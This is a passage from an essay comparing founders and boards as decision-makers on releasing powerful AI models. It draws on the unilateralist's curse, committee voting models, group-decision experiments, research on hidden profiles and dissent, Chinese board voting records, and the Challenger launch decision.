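Few critics dispute the mathematics. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) accepted the argument but replied that societies often manage the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on even if a computer screen suggests possible side effects, because later testing is meant to catch them. Markets also benefit from entrepreneurs who try things that most people think will fail. On this view, a wrong approval does little harm if someone else can still correct it.

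Armstrong made exceptions for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and named future AI as a case that combines all three. A release that the company can monitor and withdraw is more like the chemist's early hit, because later checks can still catch a mistake. Publishing a model's weights is more like releasing the rabbits, because the company can't recall the copies that others have downloaded.

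Bostrom and colleagues concede that history seems to count against their view, since much of what people now regard as progress seems to have come from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, or that pressures to conform were so strong that the curse moved society closer to the right balance. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), also suggests that the good results may have been luck. If the risks that innovators took were correlated, history may amount to one large bet on science that happened to succeed.

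Hornbein (2020) turned that concession into an objection in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. Hornbein argues that people who defy a consensus already face ridicule, lost funding, lawsuits and worse, and that an extra rule in favour of conformity would slow progress everywhere. The examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false warning of an American missile attack.

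Hornbein is probably right about most fields, but these examples do little to support unilateral releases of dangerous technology. Handwashing was easy to try and to stop, and Petrov chose to hold back. Hornbein also allows that some areas, such as weapons technology, need particular caution. One commenter on the essay proposed a sensible compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would let people keep their unusual opinions while leaving the important decisions to a group.

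Another objection is that rational people would avoid the curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online post, considers scientists who must each decide whether to publish a risky discovery. A scientist's choice matters only if nobody else publishes. In that case the others probably saw reasons against publishing, so a careful scientist should hold back too. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone stays silent whatever they think, and their silence is no longer evidence against publishing.

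The solution is for each scientist to publish only some of the time when the evidence looks favourable. For 15 scientists who are each right 75% of the time, the post puts this rate at about 15% if both mistakes are equally bad. At that rate, the group would publish a harmful discovery 43% of the time and suppress a useful one 18% of the time. If they all acted on first impressions instead, at least one of them would publish a harmful discovery almost 99% of the time. But averaged over useful and harmful discoveries, the group would still be wrong 30% of the time, compared with 25% for a single scientist deciding alone and less than 2% for a majority vote.

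So rationality weakens the curse, but agreeing on a joint decision works much better. The post also assumes that everyone wants the same outcome. For a company that wants to make money, a competitor's restraint is both a warning about the product and a chance to take the market.

### Directors who disagree about values or evidence

Sah and Stiglitz assume that everyone on the committee has the same goals, which is often untrue of real boards. Oraiopoulos and Kavadias (2020), in *Is Diversity (Un-)Biased?*, relax this assumption in a model of committees that decide whether to continue or end risky projects, such as drugs in development. Each member sees a private signal that suggests the project is good or bad. Members can differ in how much they value what the company gives up by going ahead (preference diversity) and in how far they trust the new evidence (interpretive diversity).

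An example based on their model shows why differences in preference cause trouble. A committee of five is considering a project that costs 1 and has a 50% chance of being good, in which case it will bring in 12. Each member's signal about the project is right 75% of the time. If all five think the resources would be worth 5 elsewhere, each votes according to their signal, and the majority is wrong about 10% of the time.

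Now suppose these private valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so the average is still 5. A member whose valuation is 9, perhaps because the project would take staff from their own division, votes no even after a good signal, while a member whose valuation is 1 votes yes even after a bad one. The majority is now wrong about 24% of the time, on good and bad projects alike. These differences don't cancel out, because each vote that ignores the evidence leaves the committee with one less signal.

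Oraiopoulos and Kavadias found that preference diversity made both kinds of mistake more common. The increase was steeper when the signals were accurate, because the committee then had more good information to lose. Preference diversity also prevents members from learning from each other. A member who knows that colleagues vote on the evidence can infer something from how a close vote must have split, but not if those colleagues may be defending their own departments.

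Interpretive diversity, meaning differences in how much members trusted the evidence, had a more useful effect. When the resources had valuable other uses, more diverse committees made fewer wrong approvals and more wrong refusals. Members who saw unfavourable evidence all voted no, and so did some who saw favourable evidence but didn't trust it. When the resources had few other uses, the effect reversed and the committee approved more. In both cases the committee made fewer of the more harmful mistakes. Between these two cases, interpretive diversity made no difference.

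This is weaker support for diverse boards than it sounds. Interpretive diversity in this model makes one mistake rarer and the other more common, which a company could also do by changing its approval threshold. The result comes from numerical calculations over a range of cases, not from a proof. Oraiopoulos and Kavadias did prove that preference diversity is harmful for projects that the average member neither favours nor opposes beforehand, and they checked other projects numerically. The model also covers only part of diversity of judgement, because every member receives a separate signal however diverse the committee is.

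The case against preference diversity is also limited, because the model measures mistakes by the company's own gains and losses. If the rest of a board ignores the risk to hospitals, a director who cares about it may make the board worse at maximising profit but better at avoiding harm. The finding does suggest that such a director should state this concern openly, because Oraiopoulos and Kavadias assume that members hide their preferences, and think that members who knew each other's might average them out.

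### What delay costs

Every extra approval can take time. Sah and Stiglitz note that delay postpones a project's profits and may let a competitor get there first, as in a race for a patent. They expect a committee to be quicker than a hierarchy because its members can all examine the project at once, though discussion among them would reduce that advantage. But a hierarchy takes less work. With the approval rates in the table, a chain of seven people would examine a bad release 1.4 times on average before someone stopped it, while a committee of seven would examine it seven times.

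Whether speed justifies leaving a release to the founder depends on how large a loss each mistake causes. If a wrong approval causes a loss of 100 and refusing a good release causes a loss of 1, the six-vote board's average loss per release is 2.76 lower than the founder's. Delay alone cannot cancel that advantage, because releasing something good late should cause a smaller loss than refusing it. If both mistakes cause the same loss, a majority board's advantage is only 0.17 per release, and a delay that destroys a fifth of a good release's value is enough to make the founder the better choice.

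This assumes that the danger doesn't depend on what competitors do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race between two developers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. The winner takes nearly everything, but if the system goes wrong, the catastrophe hits both. A developer who expects the other to deploy an equally dangerous system bears the same risk whether it comes first or second, so only the prize for being first affects its choice. Tan concludes that a bigger catastrophe would not slow the race.

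The conclusion depends on the rival going ahead anyway. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which developers choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint can last if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of being first. In Tan's model, a careful board faces the same rival and the same prize as a founder, so replacing one with the other would not remove the pressure to race.

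Companies have nevertheless slowed down on their own. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach had forced the company to pause its model training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" was needed. According to a report summarised by Fudan University, a laboratory that pauses alone falls behind without achieving its wider safety aims.

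Delay matters most when a threat is already spreading. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. A board is similarly slow if it has to arrange a meeting while criminals are using its company's model.

The best threshold is also different in an emergency, because failing to act is the more harmful mistake. Suppose that one alarm in ten is real, that failing to withdraw a dangerous model does 100 units of harm, and that withdrawing a harmless one does 1. Each director votes to withdraw the model in 80% of real emergencies and 30% of false alarms. The best rule is then to withdraw it if at least three of the seven directors vote to, which results in 0.36 units of harm per alarm on average. An equally accurate founder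 deciding alone would average 2.27. Requiring six votes, the best rule for releases, would average 4.24.

But if waiting for three directors lets more than about a fifth of the harm happen, the founder does better than the board. A board can avoid this problem by authorising the founder or the head of safety to withdraw a model immediately, and by requiring six votes to release it again.

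## What do experiments comparing groups with individuals find?

Experiments can show how people behave when they decide together, whereas the mathematical models have to rely on assumptions about this. The researchers set the problem, so they can usually tell a better decision from a worse one. They can also have the same people work alone and as a group, so that a group can't do better simply because its members are more able.

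### Two experiments at Princeton

The economist Alan Blinder's time as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, left him thinking that committees are slow to change course. Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, tested that impression on 100 students, mostly Princeton undergraduates, in twenty groups of five.

A computer drew balls from a virtual urn that started half red and half blue. At an unannounced point within the first ten draws, the mixture changed to 70% of one colour, and students had to name that colour. They started each round with 40 points, gained 60 for a correct answer, and lost one for each draw they were early or late. Someone who named the right colour seven draws after the change scored 93. The students played 30 rounds alone and 60 in groups of five. Half the group rounds required at least three members to agree on an answer,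 and the other half required all five.

Groups averaged 86.8 points and individuals 83.7. Groups named the wrong colour 10.7% of the time and individuals 15.7%. Excluding the first ten rounds of each kind, when players were still learning the game, shrinks the gap in scores by about a third. Blinder and Morgan calculated that a perfect strategy would average at most 89.25 points, so groups closed more than half the gap between the individuals' average and that maximum.

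The groups still did worse than Condorcet's theorem suggests. If five players are each right 84.3% of the time and judge independently, their majority should be right 97% of the time, but the groups were right only 89.3% of the time. One likely reason is that all five members watched the same balls, so an unlucky run of draws would have misled them all.

In the second experiment, students who had taken a course in macroeconomics ran a simulated central bank. They set interest rates for twenty quarters and tried to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%. At an unannounced point, a lasting change in government spending pushed the economy off course, and players had to spot it among random fluctuations. Groups averaged 88.3 points and individuals 85.3. Individuals' first rate change was in the wrong direction 15.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for groups. Groups' scores also varied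 less than half as much from game to game. This consistency may matter more for reliability than the three-point difference in average scores.

Blinder and Morgan were surprised to find that groups were no slower than individuals, measured by how much evidence they waited for. Groups waited for 6.6 draws after the urn changed, compared with 6.4 for individuals, and for 2.3 quarters in the central bank game, compared with 2.45. Neither difference was statistically significant. But Blinder and Morgan were "quite certain" that groups took longer by the clock, so the result doesn't address the worry that a board can't meet quickly enough in an emergency.

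Requiring unanimity instead of a majority made almost no difference either. Groups named the right colour 89.5% of the time under unanimity and 89.2% under majority rule, and in the central bank game they scored 88.6 and 88.0. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, changing the approval threshold has large effects because every member votes on their own judgement. In the laboratory, once three or four students agreed, the others nearly always went along immediately, so their votes added no further check. Raising a board's approval threshold would probably give a company little protection if doubtful directors behave the same way.

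### Groups with a leader

In both Princeton experiments, all group members had equal authority. In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan (2008) repeated the central bank game with 252 students at the University of California, Berkeley, in groups of four or eight. In about half of the groups, the student who had scored highest in the first stage, when students played individually, became the leader. The leader announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double points.

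Groups again scored higher than individuals, by 86.6 to 81.1, but groups with leaders did no better than groups without. After allowing for members' ability, the estimated effect of having a leader was −0.16 points, indistinguishable from zero. Members' average skill predicted a group's score better than its leader's skill did. Groups of eight beat groups of four by about 1.3 points, a difference on the edge of statistical significance, apparently by changing interest rates less often.

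This experiment does not test founder control. A founder with supervoting shares can overrule everyone else, which these leaders could not. An earlier version of the paper, *Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2007), points out that ties were rare, so the leader's extra vote hardly mattered, and that nobody had time in ninety minutes to earn the others' respect. The students also all had the same goal and never faced a crisis. The experiment does suggest that making the most skilled person the leader isn't enough to improve a group's decisions.

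### The London replication

Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, ran a similar game at the London School of Economics with 170 students in 34 committees of five. Each member entered a vote on the interest rate, and the computer applied the middle vote. Committees averaged 68 points and individuals 41.

| Experiment | Group size | Individuals' average | Groups' average |
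|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton, urn | 5 | 83.7 | 86.8 |
| Princeton, central bank | 5 | 85.3 | 88.3 |
| Berkeley, central bank | 4 or 8 | 81.1 | 86.6 |
| London, central bank | 5 | 41 | 68 |

The London gap looks so large mainly because of the scoring. Missing a target by one percentage point lowered the score by 40 points in London and by 10 in the American games, so 27 London points equal very roughly 7 American ones. Practice explains some of the rest. The students played alone at the beginning and again at the end, and by the last four rounds they averaged 51 points alone, which leaves a gap of 17.

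Lombardelli and colleagues suggest that committees did better because a majority outvotes its worst players and because members learn from seeing one another's votes. Some individuals lost control of the economy so badly that they scored far below zero, while only one committee round ended below zero, at −1.8. In the last four rounds, the middle-ranking member of each committee averaged about 55 alone, only 4 points above the overall average. By that measure, outvoting the weakest players accounts for about 4 of the 17 points. Lombardelli and colleagues credit much of the rest to members pooling their judgement.

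That probably gives learning too much credit. The computer took the middle vote in every period, so it also cancelled good players' occasional mistakes. A comparison with the middle-ranking player leaves out that benefit. Scores fell sharply when the students went back to playing alone, although they had forgotten nothing. Discussion didn't help, as committees that could discuss their votes scored 67 and those that had to vote in silence scored 69, a difference too small to mean much.

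### When each member knows something different

In these games every member of a group saw the same data. Directors often don't, and the case for a board depends partly on their knowing different things. Suppose three directors all know the same two good reasons to release a model, and each also knows one reason against it that the others haven't heard. Each director counts two reasons for and one against, so all three vote to release. If they had shared these reasons, they would have counted two for and three against. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* applies the same arithmetic to jurors, and points out that they would convict a suspect if their separate votes were counted, while a real group could share all the evidence and acquit.

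Psychologists call a decision a hidden profile when the best option becomes clear only once people pool what each of them alone knows. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the standard test. Students in groups of four chose between three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. In some groups, every member received all the facts. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and no two members read the same good ones. Together, the members of these groups still had every fact, and they were told that their information might differ.

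| | Individuals who preferred A before discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Every member had all the facts | 67% | 83% |
| Members had different facts | 23% | 18% |

Discussion improved the views of people who were already well informed but did not help those who weren't. In one version of the divided task, support for the inferior candidate B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after it. Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a group of four has a 76% chance of hearing a fact that all of them know, but only a 30% chance of hearing one that a single member knows. People also tend to argue for what they already prefer. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* adds that they fail to correct for repetition, so an argument gains weight each time somebody repeats it.

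One fully informed student was much more likely to choose A than a group of four who each knew only some of the facts, but a student with a quarter of the hidden facts chose A less than a quarter of the time. This favours a founder who talks to the testers, the lawyers and the security staff before deciding, but not a founder who has heard from only one of them.

Later experiments have repeated the result many times. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when each member had only part of the information than when every member had all of it, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups talked for longer and spent a greater share of the discussion on what everyone knew. A separate analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, summarised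 by Jarrett (2009), also found that groups spent most of their time on shared information.

The students in the imaginary election may not have cared who won, or may have disagreed about what makes a good candidate. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, removed both possibilities by giving each characteristic a numerical rating and paying people to find the best candidate. Groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

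Experienced directors do no better. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) asked 141 paid board members of Dutch non-profit organisations to choose a manager in groups of three. The task was a hidden profile, in which the facts are divided among the members. In a trial run, all eight board members who saw all the facts picked the best candidate, but only 8 of the 42 groups that reached a decision (19%) did. Of the 35 groups in which at least two members began with the same favourite, 29 chose that favourite. The directors were fairly confident that they had chosen well, but their confidence was unrelated to whether they had. Two procedures for structuring the discussion made them feel more thorough but did not make them more accurate.

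This is some of the most direct laboratory evidence about directors, but the participants had to hand back their sheets after ten minutes and argue from memory. Directors with the board papers in front of them should miss less. The researchers in all these studies also arranged the facts so that each member's share would mislead, so the results measure how badly groups do in that situation but not how often real boards face it.

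The way a group meets may matter too. *Zooming in and Zoning out* compared classroom teams working on a hidden profile in person and over Zoom, and reports that remote discussion made their decisions worse. This gives boards that meet mostly by video another reason to put important facts in writing beforehand.

### Group polarisation

Experiments from the early 1960s onwards found that discussion often moves a group past the average of its members' opinions, further in the direction they already leaned. Psychologists call this group polarisation. Lombardelli and colleagues recount two explanations. One is that people hear more arguments for the view that most of them already hold. The other is that they want to compare well with their peers, so they take up a stronger version of that view. James Stoner, who ran some of the first experiments, called the result a "risky shift", but a group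 that starts out cautious can become more cautious in the same way.

Polarisation isn't always a mistake. Stasser and Titus describe three people who each know five arguments for option A and four for option B. They all know the same arguments, except that each has one for A that the others don't. After they talk, each knows seven arguments for A and still only four for B, so they are right to feel surer of A. If they had only repeated the arguments they all knew already, they might have felt just as sure with no better reason.

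So an outsider who hears that a board became more enthusiastic about a release during a meeting can't tell from that alone whether the meeting went well. It would help to know whether anyone learned anything new, which directors could find out by writing down their opinions and reasons beforehand and comparing them with what came up in the meeting.

### How well has groupthink stood up?

The best-known account of bad group decisions is the psychologist Irving Janis's theory of groupthink. Janis argued in 1972, from studies of American foreign policy, that close-knit groups can come to value agreement over a realistic look at the alternatives, above all when a strong leader dominates and time is short. The standard example is the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. According to Lombardelli and colleagues' summary of the work, such a group could even make decisions that most of its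 members disagreed with, and the best protection was a frank exchange of views at the start of the meeting.

The claim that groups rush to agree and neglect evidence against their favoured option has held up well. Janis's explanation, that this comes from closeness among members, has held up less well, because closeness doesn't seem to be necessary. The Princeton students were mostly strangers with no leader, and they conformed within moments. Coffeng and colleagues assigned the Dutch directors to groups at random, and the groups still followed their initial majority.

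Closeness may even help a group whose members know different things. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups a crime to solve. When all members had the same clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect. When each member had unique clues, groups in which at least two people knew each other did better, because they pooled what they knew while the strangers mostly added up their opinions. Coffeng and colleagues cite other research that links familiarity with less information sharing, so the question isn't settled, but a board of friends won't necessarily fall into groupthink.

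Direct tests of Janis's theory of groupthink have also given mixed results. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, groups whose leaders invited discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts than groups whose leaders pushed their own view, but whether the members were friends made no difference. Philip Tetlock and colleagues analysed historical accounts of political decisions in 1992 and found that faulty organisation and procedures predicted groupthink, while closeness among members did not. Janis was probably right about domineering leaders and poor procedures and wrong to put so much weight on closeness. If a board is chaired by a domineering founder, appointing directors who don't know each other would leave the leadership problem in place.

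Early disagreement doesn't reliably help groups either. Stasser and Titus expected groups to identify the best candidate, A, more often if their members started out divided between B and C. These groups chose A only 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups whose members mostly began with the same favourite, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Members who disagreed about B and C had no particular reason to bring up A's strengths.

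### When groups reduce a bias and when they make it worse

Every director on a board may be overconfident, just as a founder may be. In 1996, Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer reviewed research on whether individuals or groups are more biased and found no general answer. It depends mostly on how a group turns its members' opinions into a decision, how large the group is, and how common the bias is among its members.

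Condorcet's theorem shows that majority voting can make a board either more or less reliable than its individual members. If seven directors each independently have a 60% chance of falling for a misleading argument, there is a 71% chance that a majority will fall for it. If each director's chance is 40%, the majority's chance is 29%.

If any director who sees the flaw in the argument can prove it to the rest, the board goes wrong only when all seven miss it. Even if each director has a 60% chance of missing it, that happens less than 3% of the time. The same seven people can therefore greatly reduce a bias or make it worse, depending on whether the truth is easy to demonstrate once found.

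Decisions about a powerful AI model include questions of both types. If a director notices that the testers left out the most dangerous requests, the others can check and will have to agree. But nobody can show in the same way that a 2% chance of a serious accident is too high, or that the real chance is 5%. On such questions a board will tend to follow its initial majority and keep any bias that most directors share. This fits the finding in Jarrett's summary that groups do better on problems with a correct answer.

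### Groups against their best member

Nearly all the comparisons so far are between a group and an average individual, but defenders of founders have someone exceptional in mind. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* notes that numerous studies have found groups doing worse than their best member. In its own experiments, pairs of people with similar ability did better than their better member did alone, while pairs with unequal ability did worse.

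Groups and their best members scored closer together in the economists' games. In London, committees averaged 68 points, and the best individual in each committee averaged 65. That small lead disappears if the best individual is defined as the one who scored highest alone in the final rounds, after practice, though committees still beat every other member by that measure. The Berkeley results were similar. The students who became leaders had averaged roughly 85 or 86 points alone, judging by their lead over the others, and their groups later averaged about 86. The comparison is rough, since a top score partly reflects luck and the groups had more practice. In the urn game, Blinder and Morgan found no reliable differences in skill between players, so there was hardly a best member to compare with the group.

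In these games, a group performed about as well as its best member, and nobody had to identify that member beforehand, which Lombardelli and colleagues count in favour of committees. But the group's advantage shrank as its members got better. Across the Princeton and Berkeley games, an extra point of average individual skill went with only about 0.4 extra points for the group. Some of this shrinkage is inevitable because scores are capped at 100, but the results give no reason to expect a large gain when the individual is already excellent.

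A founder needs a much larger advantage in accuracy to outperform a board whose directors judge independently than one whose directors rely on the same source. Suppose a founder and six directors each estimate the chance of a serious accident, and the board takes the plain average of all seven estimates. If all their errors are independent and none leans in a particular direction, the average is more accurate than the founder's estimate unless each director's typical error is more than 2.8 times the founder's. If the six directors all repeat the same briefing, and so make the same error, that limit falls to about 1.15. A founder who is only slightly more accurate than the briefing would then do better alone.

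Laboratory experiments can't reproduce a founder's situation. The best players were students who had learned the game that afternoon, and they were competing with classmates, not with part-time directors who had never built the product. They also saw their scores during play and could correct a bad strategy within minutes. Founders who decide on dangerous releases get little such feedback. A decade of building these systems may have taught them a great deal about making the systems work but much less about predicting the harm they do.

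## When does dissent improve a decision?

Groups in the hidden-profile experiments often failed because the members who held the missing facts had little reason to mention them. Dissent, meaning open disagreement with the favoured option, gives them a reason. A director who opposes a release has to explain why, and the explanation may include something the others haven't heard. Dissent may also encourage a colleague with similar doubts to speak up, or prompt the board to look for more evidence.

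One dissenter can free other people to use their own judgement, even if the dissenter is wrong. In experiments described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was secretly working for Asch and gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with it about 37% of the time. When one of Asch's helpers gave the right answer, the students made only about a quarter as many mistakes. When a helper gave an answer even further from the truth than the majority's, the error rate still fell to 9%.

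In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found something similar in a harder task. They asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job applicants, and divided the facts so that nobody could identify the best one without learning what the others knew. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best applicant. Groups that started with different favourites did significantly better, even if all of those favourites were wrong, and better still if one member already preferred the best applicant. This seems to be mainly because groups that disagreed discussed the facts more thoroughly.

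Stasser and Titus found no such benefit from early disagreement, but the difference in their experiment was not statistically significant, so the later experiment probably deserves more weight.

Disagreement also affects what information a group looks for. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups that agreed from the start tended to look for information that supported their preferred option. Groups that included someone with a different preference did this less, partly because their members were less confident. A board whose members all favour a release may therefore be less likely than a divided board to ask for another test.

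### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

If all the directors agree, the board could appoint one of them to argue the other side, a role known as devil's advocate. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared devil's advocates with a sincere dissenter. Some groups knew that the advocate held the assigned view, some knew that the advocate did not, and some did not know the advocate's own opinion. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than the advocate did in any of these conditions.

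Surprisingly, devil's advocates did worse even when the others knew they believed their own arguments. Perhaps people feel they can ignore an assigned argument, but may need to answer a colleague who has chosen to disagree. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, published the same year, Nemeth and colleagues also found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

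Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, found that groups using devil's advocates made better recommendations than groups that looked for consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and with each other. In Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey's experiment, real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent one-sided searches for information. An appointed critic is probably better than none, but a board would gain more from including someone who already sees the risks differently.

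### When dissent only costs time

Outside the laboratory, disagreement isn't reliably associated with better results. *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) combined earlier studies of teams and found that disagreement about the work had a correlation of −0.23 with performance, almost the same as personal conflict, at −0.22. A larger analysis, *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (de Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012), covered 116 studies and 8,880 groups and found almost no overall relationship between disagreement about the work and performance. The relationship was more favourable among senior managers, and where disagreement about the work wasn't accompanied by personal conflict. These correlations don't show that disagreement does harm, because teams that are failing for other reasons may well argue more. But they do suggest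 that a board can't improve its decisions just by arguing more.

An objection's usefulness depends partly on how often the same person objects. Suppose one release in ten is bad. If a director opposes 95% of bad releases and 90% of good ones, an objection from this director raises the chance that a release is bad only from 10% to 10.5%. If another director opposes 20% of bad releases and 1% of good ones, an objection raises the chance to 69%, and the board should take it very seriously. But this second director's silence lowers the chance only to about 8%, because the director doesn't oppose most bad releases. On a board where people rarely object, the lack of an objection is therefore weak evidence that a release is good.

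Dissent also does little good when directors agree on the facts but disagree about how much risk to accept. They can state their positions in ten minutes, and another two hours of discussion may only make each side more determined. In an emergency, a two-hour delay could also do serious harm.

### How often do directors dissent?

Since 2004, listed companies in China, unlike American companies, have had to publish how each director voted, along with dissenters' names and reasons. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao used these records to find every proposal from 2004 to 2012 that at least one independent director had opposed or abstained on. Independent directors, who have no significant business ties to the company, typically held three of a board's nine seats.

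The search turned up only 859 proposals. Dissent occurred in about 0.6% of board meetings, and only 5.9% of independent directors ever dissented. The dissenter was alone in more than two thirds of cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that China's preference for consensus may explain some of this, but they also cite a study of Israeli boards in which directors disagreed with the chief executive in only about 2% of meetings.

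Directors on these boards dissent far less often than those in the mathematical models. If three directors each independently approved 80% of good proposals, at least one of them would oppose about half of the good proposals, and more of the bad ones. Some of the gap in dissent is harmless, because many proposals are routine and directors can settle their doubts before a vote. A chairman who expects opposition can also keep a proposal off the agenda, and in a survey that Jiang and colleagues cite, chairmen had put forward 88% of all proposals. But the gap is so large that a unanimous vote on a real board can't count as several independent judgements.

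Jiang and colleagues compared directors who had voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies could not explain who dissented. When a proposal divided the independent directors, each had on average a 34% chance of dissenting. A director ten years older than a colleague was about three percentage points less likely to dissent. Directors with more seats on other boards or more favourable press coverage dissented more often, and so did lawyers. Chief executives and chairmen of other companies dissented least, and directors with social ties to the company's leaders also dissented less.

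Job security seems to matter as well. Independent directors in China can serve at most two terms, so those in their second term have no reappointment to lose. First-term directors were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than second-term colleagues voting on the same proposal, and industry experience did not explain the difference.

Dissent was less common in companies with a more dominant largest shareholder and more common where the next-largest shareholders held concentrated stakes. The first finding is directly relevant to founder control, although many of the dominant shareholders in the sample were state bodies. Dominant owners may choose compliant directors, or their directors may see no point in objecting. Differences in how long directors had served were the only measured form of board diversity significantly related to whether anyone dissented.

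### What happens after a director says no?

Proposals that a director opposed still passed 92% of the time. Dissent had more effect outside the boardroom. On the day a company disclosed a dissenting vote, press coverage of it and the disputed issue rose to more than eight times the usual level. Share prices fell by 2% to 2.6% relative to the market in the weeks around the announcement, banks lent the company less, and the securities regulator nearly always investigated. Jiang and colleagues call this passive monitoring, because the director informs others without directly changing the company's decision. Dissent may also stop some bad proposals before they reach a vote, because managers have less reason to put them to directors who are ready to object.

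About 10.7% of dissenters left the board before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of other directors, and companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters and 55.6% of the others. But over the next three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats on other boards than silent colleagues from the same board. This roughly offset their greater losses, though the gain was statistically significant only among less well-known directors. Regulators were also more lenient towards directors who had objected to a proposal that later got the company into trouble.

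In *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, Du, Hou and colleagues (2018) found that independent directors in China who objected to major decisions lost more board seats and gained fewer new ones than those who did not. They studied the opinions that these directors have to publish about major decisions, which are separate from their votes. Only 138 of 10,142 opinions from 2005 to 2010 were anything other than favourable. The directors who gave those 138 opinions held an average of 1.59 board seats at the time and 1.02 two years later. Much of that fall would have happened anyway, partly because of term limits, and directors who had raised no objection lost seats a little over half as fast. Objectors still fared worse after the researchers allowed for age, pay and other personal differences.

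The two studies may both be right, because they compare dissenters with different people. Jiang and colleagues compare them with other directors on the same board, while Du and colleagues compare them with directors at all kinds of companies, most of which had no open dispute. Suppose that after a scandal, silent directors lose 0.4 seats each and dissenters lose 0.25, while directors of untroubled companies lose 0.1. Dissenters would then be 0.15 seats better off than the silent directors on their own board and 0.15 worse off than directors of untroubled companies. Serving on a troubled board would hurt a director's career, but dissenting would reduce the harm.

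Another explanation, from Du and colleagues, is that controlling shareholders choose the directors of many Chinese companies and prefer undemanding ones. Investors seem to value demanding directors, since share prices rose slightly at other companies where an objector was also a director, after allowing for other factors. The rise was smaller where controlling shareholders were more entrenched. A founder who picks the directors could create the same problem at an AI company, but the Chinese evidence can't show how large it would be.

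### The Challenger launch decision

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was for a freezing night, and they feared the cold would make the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints too stiff to seal properly. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

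NASA managers on the conference call strongly challenged Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk among themselves. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior executive then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch without asking the engineers to vote. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next day, killing all seven people on board.

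The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded in its 1986 report that Thiokol's management had changed its position "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also found that the senior NASA officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against the launch or that its engineers still opposed it. The engineers were right and objected in time, but their objections reached only people who had already decided to overrule them.

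The engineers' evidence was also less persuasive than it could have been. The discussion focused on flights with O-ring damage, which showed no clear link between damage and temperature. The commission later looked at all the flights and found damage on all four at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. The engineers might have won the argument if they had had a day to prepare and a chart showing all the flights.

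Engineers also testified that the managers expected them to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. That is like changing a board's rule so that six votes are needed to stop a model's release, rather than to approve it. A company can make the same change without noticing, by expecting objectors to prove their case.

The *Challenger* disaster shows that allowing people to speak isn't enough if their objections don't reach whoever makes the decision. It can't show how often engineers' objections are correct, because it is a single case that people remember because the dissenters were right. Investigators of a disaster also have no reason to list the warnings that managers overruled before successful flights.

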